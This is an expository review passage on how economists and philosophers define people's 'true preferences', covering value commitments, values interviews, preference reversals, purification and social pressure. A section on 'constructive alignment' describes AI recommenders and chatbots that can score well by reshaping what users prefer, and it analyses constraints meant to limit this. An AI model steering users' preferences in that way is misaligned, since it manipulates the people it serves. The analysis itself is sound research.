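Grace chose badly because she misunderstood what would help, but people who understand the consequences can also choose against their values. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses Joe, who cares about his health but is likely to take cake instead of fruit when a cafeteria displays the cake prominently. To find Joe's true preference, DesRoches looks at his value commitments. Joe is committed to his health if he feels positively about it, regards it as giving him reasons to act, and keeps caring about it across situations. If he plans his eating on that basis, the choices that fit the plan express what DesRoches calls his values-based preferences.

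One argument for sticking to the plan is that always acting on the preference of the moment fails by standards Joe holds at every moment. Suppose he faces the choice at 100 lunches, and each time he is about to choose, he wants cake at that lunch and fruit at the other 99. If he always acts on that preference, he will eat cake 100 times. But even with the cake in front of him, he prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake.

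Joe could protect himself by drinking a litre of water before lunch to dull his craving, but this would be uncomfortable. DesRoches thinks he would do better to be "resolute", which means choosing a plan and following it even when another option looks more attractive. He would then get the same healthy lunch without the water.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden had pointed out that Joe might also value spontaneity and life's small pleasures. DesRoches agrees that Joe needn't always eat fruit. A healthy plan can include some cake, and Joe can reconsider his commitment and give it up. For other cases, DesRoches borrows a test from the philosopher David Gauthier. When Joe has a craving, he should ask whether he would be willing to act on every craving at least that strong. If he would, he can reasonably have the cake.

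This lets Joe judge his own choices but makes them harder for anyone else to judge. One slice of cake in 100 lunches is no evidence of a mistake, and DesRoches admits there is no clear point at which a healthy pattern becomes an unhealthy one. He also says the account applies only to people who have such a commitment, typically those who recognise they have a problem with self-control. Even for them, he treats satisfying values-based preferences as evidence that they are better off, not as what being better off consists of.

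### Interviewing people about their values

DesRoches starts with a value Joe is already known to have. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, proposes discovering people's values by asking what they pay attention to when they choose. Someone who makes a witty remark has usually been looking out for witty things to say. Edelman calls such a habit an attentional policy, and he thinks it reveals more about the person than the choice of one remark over another.

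People follow some policies only for their benefits, as when a driver watches the road to avoid crashing. Other policies are part of how a person wants to live. Edelman calls these constitutive and identifies them with the person's values. For example, someone may decide to be more open with friends because she thinks openness is part of a good friendship. To tell the two kinds apart, an interviewer can ask whether the person would gladly drop the policy if she could get its benefits without it, or hand it over to a clone. Most drivers would be happy for a clone to watch the road, but few people would want a clone to be open with their friends for them.

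Edelman would use the answers to decide which choices should count towards measures of welfare. Janet takes a soul-crushing job because she has to feed her children, and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she will have considered many things besides jobs, and her choice expresses her values. If she was looking for any job that would pay for food, Edelman thinks her choice mostly reflects a tough situation and would not count it as a preference for the job.

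The clone test seems to identify only some of the things people want for their own sake. Janet might happily let a clone earn the money, but this doesn't mean she values her children's welfare only as a means to something else. The test shows whether she values the activity, but she may care far more about the result. Edelman partly allows for this by suggesting that interviewers ask people like Janet whether they wish their options had been different. He also concedes that his method requires more introspection and skill at putting things into words than recording choices does, and that the answers are much harder to verify.

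Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned the method into an automated interview. They recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made or people they admired. It then wrote a "values card" listing what they paid attention to, and they could edit the card.

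The cards are meant to answer the objection that values are too vague to guide anyone. "Honesty" can mean several things, and Klingefjord and colleagues show how it might be split into separate cards. One person pays attention to how others could misinterpret her words, another to how strong the evidence is for what she says, and a third to whether she feels at ease saying it.

Participants also compared values by judging whether people in stories written by GPT-4 had become wiser when they moved from one value to another. A person counted as wiser if the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with other important values. The median participant took 15 minutes. The study produced 85 distinct values and 100 comparisons on which a majority agreed.

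| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who ended up with a values card | 97% |
| Participants who felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Participants who thought their value had a fair place among the others | 89% |

These figures show that most people can take part in such an interview and are content with the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that the cards captured values the participants already had. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, drafted the cards and wrote the stories, so people may have agreed with the text because it was well written. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could carry the model's biases. They didn't test whether the cards predicted anyone's choices. They also asked what a chatbot should consider, which may differ from what a person wants in their own life.

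When participants saw a mixture of cards, they approved 38.2% of those written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply beyond the situation in which people first described them. But the rates might also be similar because the cards were general enough to sound sensible anywhere, in which case they would still be too vague.

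### The case for thick models of value

In philosophy, a "thick" concept both describes something and evaluates it. Calling someone honest praises them and describes how they behave, whereas "better" only evaluates. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and institutions need thick models of value, which represent what a value is about and how it relates to other values.

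Proponents of this view criticise two alternatives, which are to represent values as a list of preferences or to write them down in ordinary language and let an AI interpret them. A list of preferences mixes values with habits, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same on the list whether the reason is ambition or pressure. Economists can try to exclude distorted preferences, but then they have to decide what counts as full information or as a distortion, and they can't work that out from the preferences themselves. Instructions in ordinary language are too vague. If an AI is told to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the AI should supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

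Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure. A model can limit what values may be about, as Klingefjord and colleagues do by excluding things that matter only as a means to something else. It can require a value to come from real practices or moral situations. It can check that the value serves a recognised function, such as helping people live together. Or it can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an oversight. They say that work on such models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

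They compare these requirements to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what people say. The comparison is too generous, because a rule about form can exclude content that people care about. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule and look for a value behind it, such as helping someone find people with more life experience. A believer could reply that obedience is the value and that the replacement leaves out God. In the study, people who first gave more ideological answers were just as likely as others to feel that their values expressed what they cared about, so the translation may have lost little for most of them. But Edelman and colleagues still have to decide what counts as a value, which is the kind of outside judgement they object to when economists correct preferences.

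### When values conflict

If preferences get their authority from values, then what a person truly prefers is unclear when their values conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank one option above the other or to judge them equally good.

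One reply is that many conflicts between values can be resolved on closer inspection. Honesty and tact may suit different occasions, or a broader value such as respect for the other person may explain when each should come first. Klingefjord and colleagues found no resolution about 4% of the time, and in those cases they made no recommendation. But participants had already refined their values with a chatbot's help, so conflicts may be more common outside the study.

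Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, instead model each person as having several rankings, which can conflict and all of which have authority. Someone deciding how an automated vehicle should behave may want it to save as many people as possible and also to save her family. If she has to choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers, these priorities conflict, and a forced answer may be arbitrary. In simulations, they found that forced answers could lead a computer to learn a person's priorities less accurately. Letting people report that they were torn or indifferent could considerably reduce the number of questions the computer needed.

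This seems the better reply, though it means giving up the idea that everyone has a true preference between any two options. If a person's values don't settle the choice, an adviser has no basis for calling either option a mistake.

### Reasons given after the fact

Another objection is that people often choose first and find reasons later. Some psychologists, including Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, deny that reasons typically move people to act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that reasons can still justify an action they didn't cause, and that an AI might do well to act on the reasons that would justify a person's choices.

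This changes what the view claims. If Joe picks cake because it is at the front and later says that he values spontaneity, his reason can't explain the preference he had at the counter. It may show what he is willing to endorse, but then its authority comes from his endorsement, so the objections to the endorsement view apply.

Edelman's more direct answer is to check whether the value already guided the person before the choice. Someone who really tries to be open with friends should be able to recall recent opportunities to do so, including some she passed up, and to say when openness would be out of place. These details are harder to invent than a slogan, though a fluent person could probably do it. Dietrich and List's model is less vulnerable to the objection because it doesn't require people to know their own weighing relations. An observer could try to infer Leila's from what she eats,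 without asking for her reasons.

### Whether a utility function already contains the values

An economist could object that none of this is needed. If Leila values health, her utility function already reflects that by giving healthy dinners higher numbers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function can combine separate judgements about values such as beauty and health. But giving each option a single number implies that a person can always trade these values off against each other, and the number doesn't record why they made a particular trade-off.

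Dietrich and List consider whether an economist could keep Leila's utility function fixed and treat every change in her preferences as a response to new information. They think this fails in cases like a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of bars because he expects that, once inside, he will find the wine vividly appealing and prefer to drink. He wouldn't learn anything new by going in, and his preference might change back when he left, whereas people normally retain information they have learned.

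The economist has a better reply, which Dietrich and List concede. Like Thoma, the economist can describe each option as the chooser sees it. Leila's perception of the soup and the fish changes after her illness, and she now sees them as healthy. Her weighing relation then becomes an ordinary, stable preference relation over perceived options, and the two descriptions predict the same choices. Dietrich and List suggest that psychologists may have to decide which one better describes how people think. Under either description, an economist who wants to predict Leila's order has to know which properties she will notice when she reads the menu.

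## The view that preferences are made up when a question is asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often have neither preferences nor values that would produce them before anyone asks. The views covered so far mostly assume otherwise. Lichtenstein and Slovic held that people form many preferences when they face a question, using whatever it brings to mind, so another question about the same options can produce a different preference. They didn't claim this about every preference. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for years already knows whether she likes it, but few people have a ready answer about an unfamiliar gamble or about how much salary they would give up for a shorter commute.

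### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which they reported in 1971. Subjects consider two bets with about the same average payoff, one of them much safer than the other. This pair is typical:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
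| Risky bet | 11 in 36 | $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Subjects first choose the bet they would rather play. Later they see each bet by itself and name the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the risky one. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 subjects asked more for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was much rarer.

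The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the procedure, and in 1979 they repeated the experiment with tighter controls. When subjects played for real money and chose the safe bet, they priced the risky one higher 70% of the time. When they chose the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher only 13% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that asking people for a price draws their attention to the money. People start from the $16 prize and don't lower the figure enough for the poor odds. When they choose between the bets, they give more weight to the odds. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, an economist who wants to know which bet a subject truly prefers has two answers and no obvious reason to trust either.

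Ordinary goods raise the same problem. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Every student would leave with either a mug or some money, yet the median value of a mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but we can't conclude from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

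### Reasons for choices people didn't make

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found that people will even defend an option they rejected. In a 2005 experiment they ran with colleagues, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. Three times per subject, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

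Subjects noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials, or at most 26% if we include the cases they mentioned later. In the rest, they explained why they had picked a face they had just turned down, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

The experiment is stronger evidence against the reasons people give for their choices than against the choices themselves. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because a subject might have liked the first face better and then failed to keep track of it. It matters most to the views that rely on reasons or endorsement, because these subjects sincerely endorsed a choice they only thought they had made.

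### Stable preferences and noisy answers

Preference reversals might instead occur because people have stable preferences but report them with random error. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) points out that if choices and valuations contain different amounts of error, the two methods will usually give different results even when nobody's preferences change.

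In an invented example, a lottery is worth exactly $12 to Owen, and an experimenter offers him $10 instead of it. His errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $4 when he chooses and $2 when he states a value. He will choose the $10 about 31% of the time, but he will value the lottery below $10 only about 16% of the time. A researcher comparing the two percentages would conclude that choosing makes Owen more cautious. If the offer were $14, the percentages would be 69% and 84%, and the researcher would conclude that choosing makes him less cautious.

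If preferences are stable, both methods must put the majority on the same side, provided that errors are symmetric and unrelated to people's preferences, and that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this on 323 earlier experiments and on another 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

| Share of experiments in which | Earlier experiments | Recent studies |
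|---|---|---|
| The safer option did better in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| The usual test found a significant difference between the methods | 67% | 55% |
| The two majorities disagreed | 45% | 23% |
| They disagreed by more than chance would explain | 20% | 12% |

Between 80% and 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. If the only assumption is that errors are symmetric, the share that conflicts with stable preferences falls to 3% in the first group of experiments and to zero in the second.

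But consistency with stable preferences is a weak test, and O'Donoghue and colleagues found a further problem for stable preferences when they compared each person's choice with that person's own valuation. They looked at people who had valued a lottery at almost exactly the sum on offer. When that sum was below the average valuation, these people had given unusually low values, and some of the shortfall was probably error. Most of them should therefore have slightly preferred the lottery to the money, but 55% took the money.

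Tests based on a more detailed model, in which preferences and errors follow bell curves, rejected stable average preferences in 77% or 82% of 84 sets of experiments, depending on the estimation method. But the departures didn't follow the pattern people expected from Lichtenstein and Slovic's work. Choosing made people more cautious in about half of the sets and less cautious in the rest. It tended to make them more cautious when they chose between a sure sum and a lottery with two possible outcomes, and less cautious when the lottery had three.

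Some of these rejections may come from the assumptions, since the valuations weren't in fact symmetric. The same model implies a correlation of at least about 0.3 to 0.4 in most sets between the preferences behind people's choices and those behind their valuations, which would be surprising if people were inventing each answer from nothing. Random error doesn't explain the mug results well, though, because errors that are as likely to raise a price as to lower it would have little effect on the median. The evidence best fits the view that people have rough preferences and work out the details partly in response to the question.

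### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Many economists who accept that choices depend on irrelevant details still want to measure welfare by preferences. Their method, preference purification, treats the resulting inconsistencies as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the consistent preferences underneath. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, say these policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

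Infante and colleagues argue that purifying preferences assumes a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Purified preferences have to be consistent, or economists couldn't use them to tell which of two conflicting choices was the mistake. They also have to be the person's own, or the economist would be imposing a standard. So everyone must have some hidden way of reasoning that would produce complete and consistent preferences if nothing interfered. Psychologists have described many mechanisms that interfere, but nobody has described how this reasoning would work.

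One possible source of a full set of preferences is the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking probably evolved later, to support automatic thinking, so there is no particular reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

They also imagine a change in Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front. They give him every advantage on Thaler and Sunstein's list, so that he becomes SuperReasoner, with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and complete information. He knows exactly what cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he may still find that his reasons don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If he follows that feeling, it is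 hard to say what error of reasoning he has made. Even if a rational person must always have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to pick one arbitrarily, and his pick wouldn't be a preference that Joe already has.

Infante and colleagues accept that the argument has limits. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake by any reasonable standard. Ron also made a mistake when he chose the wrong pneumonia drug. We can call these choices mistakes without assuming an inner agent with a complete set of preferences.

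They also don't object to economists who tidy up inconsistent data to fit a model, provided the economists don't claim to have discovered what people really want. A model of unemployment may need a single home address for every worker, so an economist has to assign one to people who have two, but that doesn't mean the assigned address was the worker's true address all along.

### Consistency without the inner agent

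Daniel Hausman, who defends purification as a way to measure welfare, agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that he needs one. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) describes Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar. She knows that binges are bad for her and regrets them straight afterwards. Hausman thinks we can infer from these facts, without any theory of what goes on inside her, that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that his argument still depends on an inner rational agent.

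Hausman's example is persuasive, but mainly because everything except the binge suggests the same preference. If the woman also valued an occasional treat and regretted her stricter days, the method would give no clear answer.

Beck thinks the dispute has stalled because defenders of purification haven't explained what purified preferences are, if they aren't the output of an inner agent. His explanation distinguishes two kinds of rationality. A person is procedurally rational if she arrived at her attitudes by reasoning correctly, and structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. On his account, purified preferences are the ones a person would have if she were structurally rational. They needn't exist anywhere in her mind.

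This seems to answer the complaint about psychology. But an editor can often correct a muddled essay in several ways, so the account is incomplete without a way to tell which corrected version counts.

### Looking for a flat

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) makes this the main objection to purification. She grants that people ought to have complete, consistent and stable preferences, and that purified preferences are the ones people should have given their underlying desires, rather than ones they already have. Purification can still fail, because there may be nothing that determines which consistent preferences a person should have.

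Her examples are about renting a flat. Suppose Maya is comparing these five, which all cost the same:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature | Fixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Short | Far | Tasteful |
| B | Large | Long | Close | Tacky |
| C | Small | Medium | Close | – |
| D | Medium | Short | Far | – |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance | – |

After an annoying journey home, Maya wants A. The next day she sees pictures of the countryside on the estate agent's wall and wants B. She agrees that neither the journey nor the pictures should affect her decision.

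She compares the other three by counting advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, which exposes her to the same money pump as the stamp collector.

Maya has never settled how much commuting a larger flat is worth. That is different from being indifferent between C and D. If she were exactly indifferent, she would prefer even a slightly larger flat in D's building to C. Instead, she might be just as torn between C and a flat one square metre larger than D, or five. She would clearly choose a large enough flat in that building over C, but her desires don't fix the exact size at which her preference changes.

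Vague desires cause similar problems. Maya wants a tasteful flat, but replacing one ornate door handle can't turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. Over a long series of such changes, her indifference could fail to be transitive, like the coffee drinker's with the grains of sugar.

To become consistent, Maya would have to make her preferences more precise. She could decide that ten minutes of commuting is worth five square metres, or eight. Either decision would fit the desires she began with, and consistency favours neither. Until she decides, there may be no fact about whether A or B is better for her by her own standards. Even if Maya ought to have some precise set of preferences, it doesn't follow that there is already a precise set an economist can use to measure her welfare.

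Even her decision might not be enough to make her interests more definite. It would be if she really came to care more about space. But if she only adopted a rule to stop going round in circles, her desires would be as vague as before, and her welfare might be too.

People whose choices follow the pattern in Allais's example can become consistent by taking either the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about them determines which would better fit their attitude to risk.

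She gives two practical reasons to care. First, a policy might push Maya towards one flat when going back and forth was doing her no harm. Second, when a person's own desires don't settle what they prefer, an economist may settle it using someone else's values. Writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and one well-known method for correcting choices about risk in effect makes people neutral towards risk.

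Fumagalli argued that economists can often work from the consistent core of someone's choices. Thoma's argument doesn't rule that out, because it applies only where people's desires are unsettled. Beck's answer is to treat purified preferences as evidence of what is good for people and to let other considerations help decide between the possible corrections. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to prefer the healthier correction, but points out that the economist is then no longer relying only on the person's own view of her interests.

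### A ranking with gaps

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a ranking that can leave some options unranked. They separate the objects a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how good the objects are for the person. In Joe's cafeteria, the objects are cake and fruit, and their positions on the counter are ancillary conditions. One object ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

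Suppose Maya also sees a damp basement, and an observer records what she chooses on two days.

| Options | After a bad commute | After seeing the pictures | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | None |
| A and the basement | A | A | A is better |
| B and the basement | B | B | B is better |

The observer can say that either flat would be better for Maya than the basement, but can't say which of A and B is better. Thoma wants this result because Maya's own desires don't determine which flat is better either.

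The rule also breaks her circle. When C, D and E are all available, she has to pick one. If she picks C, D no longer ranks above C, because she has chosen C when D was available. C still ranks above E, and E above D, but neither C nor D ranks above the other.

Such a ranking can have too many gaps to be of much use, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out suspect choices, such as ones made when people couldn't take in the information. If Maya had misread the length of B's commute on the second day, the observer could discard that day's choice and rank A above B. This is partly a return to purification, but it doesn't require filling every gap in the ranking. Thoma notes that economists have used the approach to assess which pension plan people should be enrolled in if they don't choose one.

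The ranking is only as good as the decisions about what to leave out. An observer who didn't know that Tony wrongly thinks his favourite pizzeria is closed would rank the other pizzeria first. A later section discusses how anyone could detect such mistakes.

The observer must also decide which conditions are ancillary. Some changes of preference with context are sensible, as when someone wants soup on a cold day and salad on a hot one. A more moderate defence of true preferences therefore allows them to depend on context, and the observer has to ask why context affected a particular choice. It makes sense to correct Joe's choice if he took the cake because he didn't see the fruit, but there may be nothing to correct if he took it because a beautifully displayed cake is more fun to eat. Asking why Joe chose the cake seems right, although the choice-blindness experiment suggests that his own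 explanation may be unreliable.

### Judging institutions by the opportunities they give

Robert Sugden goes further and gives up preferences as the standard. His opportunity criterion is, roughly, that it is better for people to have more options, whatever they then choose. A cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit is better for Joe than one that offers only fruit, and nobody has to find out which he truly prefers. Sugden showed that competitive markets do well by this standard even if people's preferences are inconsistent, because they let people make any exchange that both sides are willing to make at the time.

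The criterion depends on a different idea of whom economists advise. Infante and colleagues say that welfare economists usually address an imaginary planner who wants to do people good and so needs to know what is good for them. If economists addressed citizens instead, the citizens might well say they want public officials to respect their choices, even though they know those choices sometimes depend on what is at the front of the counter.

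This avoids having to reconstruct preferences, but it leaves many questions unanswered. It can't help the cafeteria's manager decide what to put at the front, because Joe has the same options either way. Nor can it compare two menus when each includes something the other lacks, unless someone can say which item matters more. It also fits poorly with Jack's case, because he might be glad if the shop near his house stopped selling cigarettes. And a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't just offer more options, because she has to decide what the patient would want.

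### When a system helps to form the preferences it serves

If questions help to create preferences, anything that keeps asking people what they want will influence what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply this idea to AI systems such as video recommenders and chatbots. A system that learns from people's choices and then shapes their later choices can succeed by changing what they prefer. They therefore propose judging a system partly by how it changes preferences over time.

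They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. All four change with age, mood and experience, and people form them partly through contact with other people and with technology. In the model, the next state of the world (x), of the person's preferences (θ) and of the person's beliefs (b) depends on the present states and on two things about the system:

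(x, θ, b) at the next step ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here a is what the system does, such as recommending a video, and m is how it presents things, such as playing the next video automatically. The symbol ~ means the next state is probabilistic. Most AI training methods treat θ as fixed and leave it out of the states the system can change.

The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five conditions:

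| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's layers of preference stays within a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, the person has little regret about how things went |
| Bounded influence | The system doesn't move the person's preferences too far or too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | The factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow, on average |
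| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what the person wants, the system keeps their options open |

Reflective endorsement would be a weak safeguard by itself. The judgment at the end comes from preferences that the system has helped to shape, so an app that made someone love it would pass. Bounded influence is meant to guard against this. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention, or a human tutor if the system is a teaching tool. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, then:

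Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B limits the total influence over the period. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of just under δ.

They present the model as a sketch and leave open important choices about how to measure each layer, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. The model assumes there is a fact about how well the person's life goes over the period, which the system can only estimate. A critic who thinks preferences are unsettled in the way Maya's are could ask whether there is always such a fact.

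Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation but not cases where someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Under that baseline, an app that left Jack's craving for cigarettes unchanged would satisfy the limits on influence, but an app that quickly helped him lose the craving might not.

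## Why people's statements depart from what they want, and by how much

Preference reversals suggest that some people have no exact preference until a question prompts one. But people who know what they want also give misleading answers, and researchers have measured how much some of the causes distort those answers. These causes affect different parts of a person's outlook. A man who hides an opinion from his neighbours still has the same values, but the values of someone who has stopped wanting what she can't have may have changed.

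### Social pressure

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he argues that people weigh three payoffs when they take a public position: intrinsic utility from the outcome itself, expressive utility from saying what they really think, and reputational utility from other people's reactions. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives the example of a man choosing a position on a scale from 0 to 100. The man wants the outcome to be 30 and would like to say so, but other people would most approve of 70. He will declare 30 if he cares little about his reputation. He will declare 70 if he cares little about expressing himself and doesn't think he can affect the outcome. If he cares about all three, he will probably declare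 something in between.

People often have only two sides to choose from. In an invented example, a village of 1,000 people holds an open meeting about a wind farm. Petra wants the wind farm and has to speak either for or against it. It is worth 100 to her, but speaking for it raises its chances by only 1 in 1,000, which is worth 0.1. Saying what she thinks is worth 6 to her. Her reputation is worth 10 times the share of villagers who publicly take the same side as she does.

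| Share she expects to speak for it | Payoff from speaking for | Payoff from speaking against | Petra speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 + 6 + 1 = 7.1 | 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 | Against |
| 30% | 0.1 + 6 + 3 = 9.1 | 0 + 0 + 7 = 7 | For |

Petra wants the wind farm equally in both rows. She changes sides when she expects just under 20% of the village to speak for it. The intrinsic payoff hardly matters because one person has so little influence on the outcome. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), which presents an earlier version of the model, leaves it out for that reason.

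When Petra speaks up, she may prompt a neighbour whose threshold is slightly higher to do the same, and that neighbour may prompt another. Kuran uses this process to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In a study from September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. If many Iranians were hiding their opposition, a small increase in visible dissent could have brought much of it into the open.

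Rasmusen points out that people may have other reasons to misstate their views. Someone who wants to influence a decision might exaggerate, so Petra could ask for two wind farms in the hope of getting one. People may also follow others, without hiding anything, because they trust their judgement, as when a group at a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes.

Cass Sunstein, reviewing Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* in *The New Republic*, objects to treating private preferences as the true ones. Some racists are ashamed of their racism, so what they say in public may be closer to what they think is right. If true preferences are the ones a person endorses, social pressure may have made these people's statements more accurate.

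### What Saudi husbands thought other husbands thought

One of the best studies of social pressure, *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. They attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for guessing accurately how many others in the room had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

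Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among the men who weren't told, 23% chose the app. Being told raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

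| Wife had, according to her husband | Husband not told | Increase if told |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 10 points |
| Had an interview for one | 1% | 5 points |

More wives of the informed men also had jobs outside the home, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The men might have answered even the anonymous survey dishonestly, so Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Of those asked directly, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Others took part in a "list experiment", in which each man saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many he supported, so nobody could tell which ones. Only some of the lists included women's right to work. If the average count was 2.8 with that item and 2.0 without it, for example, 80% of the men must support it. The actual estimate was also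 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly, so the men seem to have been honest when they answered anonymously.

The pressure therefore affected their behaviour more than their survey answers. A man who passed up the app because he feared his neighbours' disapproval would seem to oppose his wife's working. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) makes a similar point about riots. Someone may join a riot against the government only because he thinks it is dangerous to stay out of it, not because he wants a new government.

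But pressure doesn't explain everything the men did. About two thirds of those who learned the true number still took the gift card, and a man can think women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to. The information may also have persuaded some opponents. The researchers couldn't check this directly because they didn't ask for the men's opinions again, but they report that the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start.

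Women responded to the information too. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 percentage points higher among women who had learned that 82% of young married men supported women working. A later study of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate this support, but found markedly different patterns on questions about the effects on family life.

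### Questions with nothing at stake

Economists often want to know what people would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river, so they ask them. Respondents don't have to pay the amount they state, and their answers tend to be too high. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. It can occur even when what people value stays the same. A respondent can say that a cleaner river is worth £50 to her without considering what she would have to give up to pay for it.

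Estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay vary widely. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 studies and concluded that people overstate it by a factor of about 3 on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, later found a median factor of 1.35. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) used a much larger set of studies, and *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered only things people buy for themselves.

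| Analysis | Studies | Average ratio of stated to real value | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 1.21 | – |

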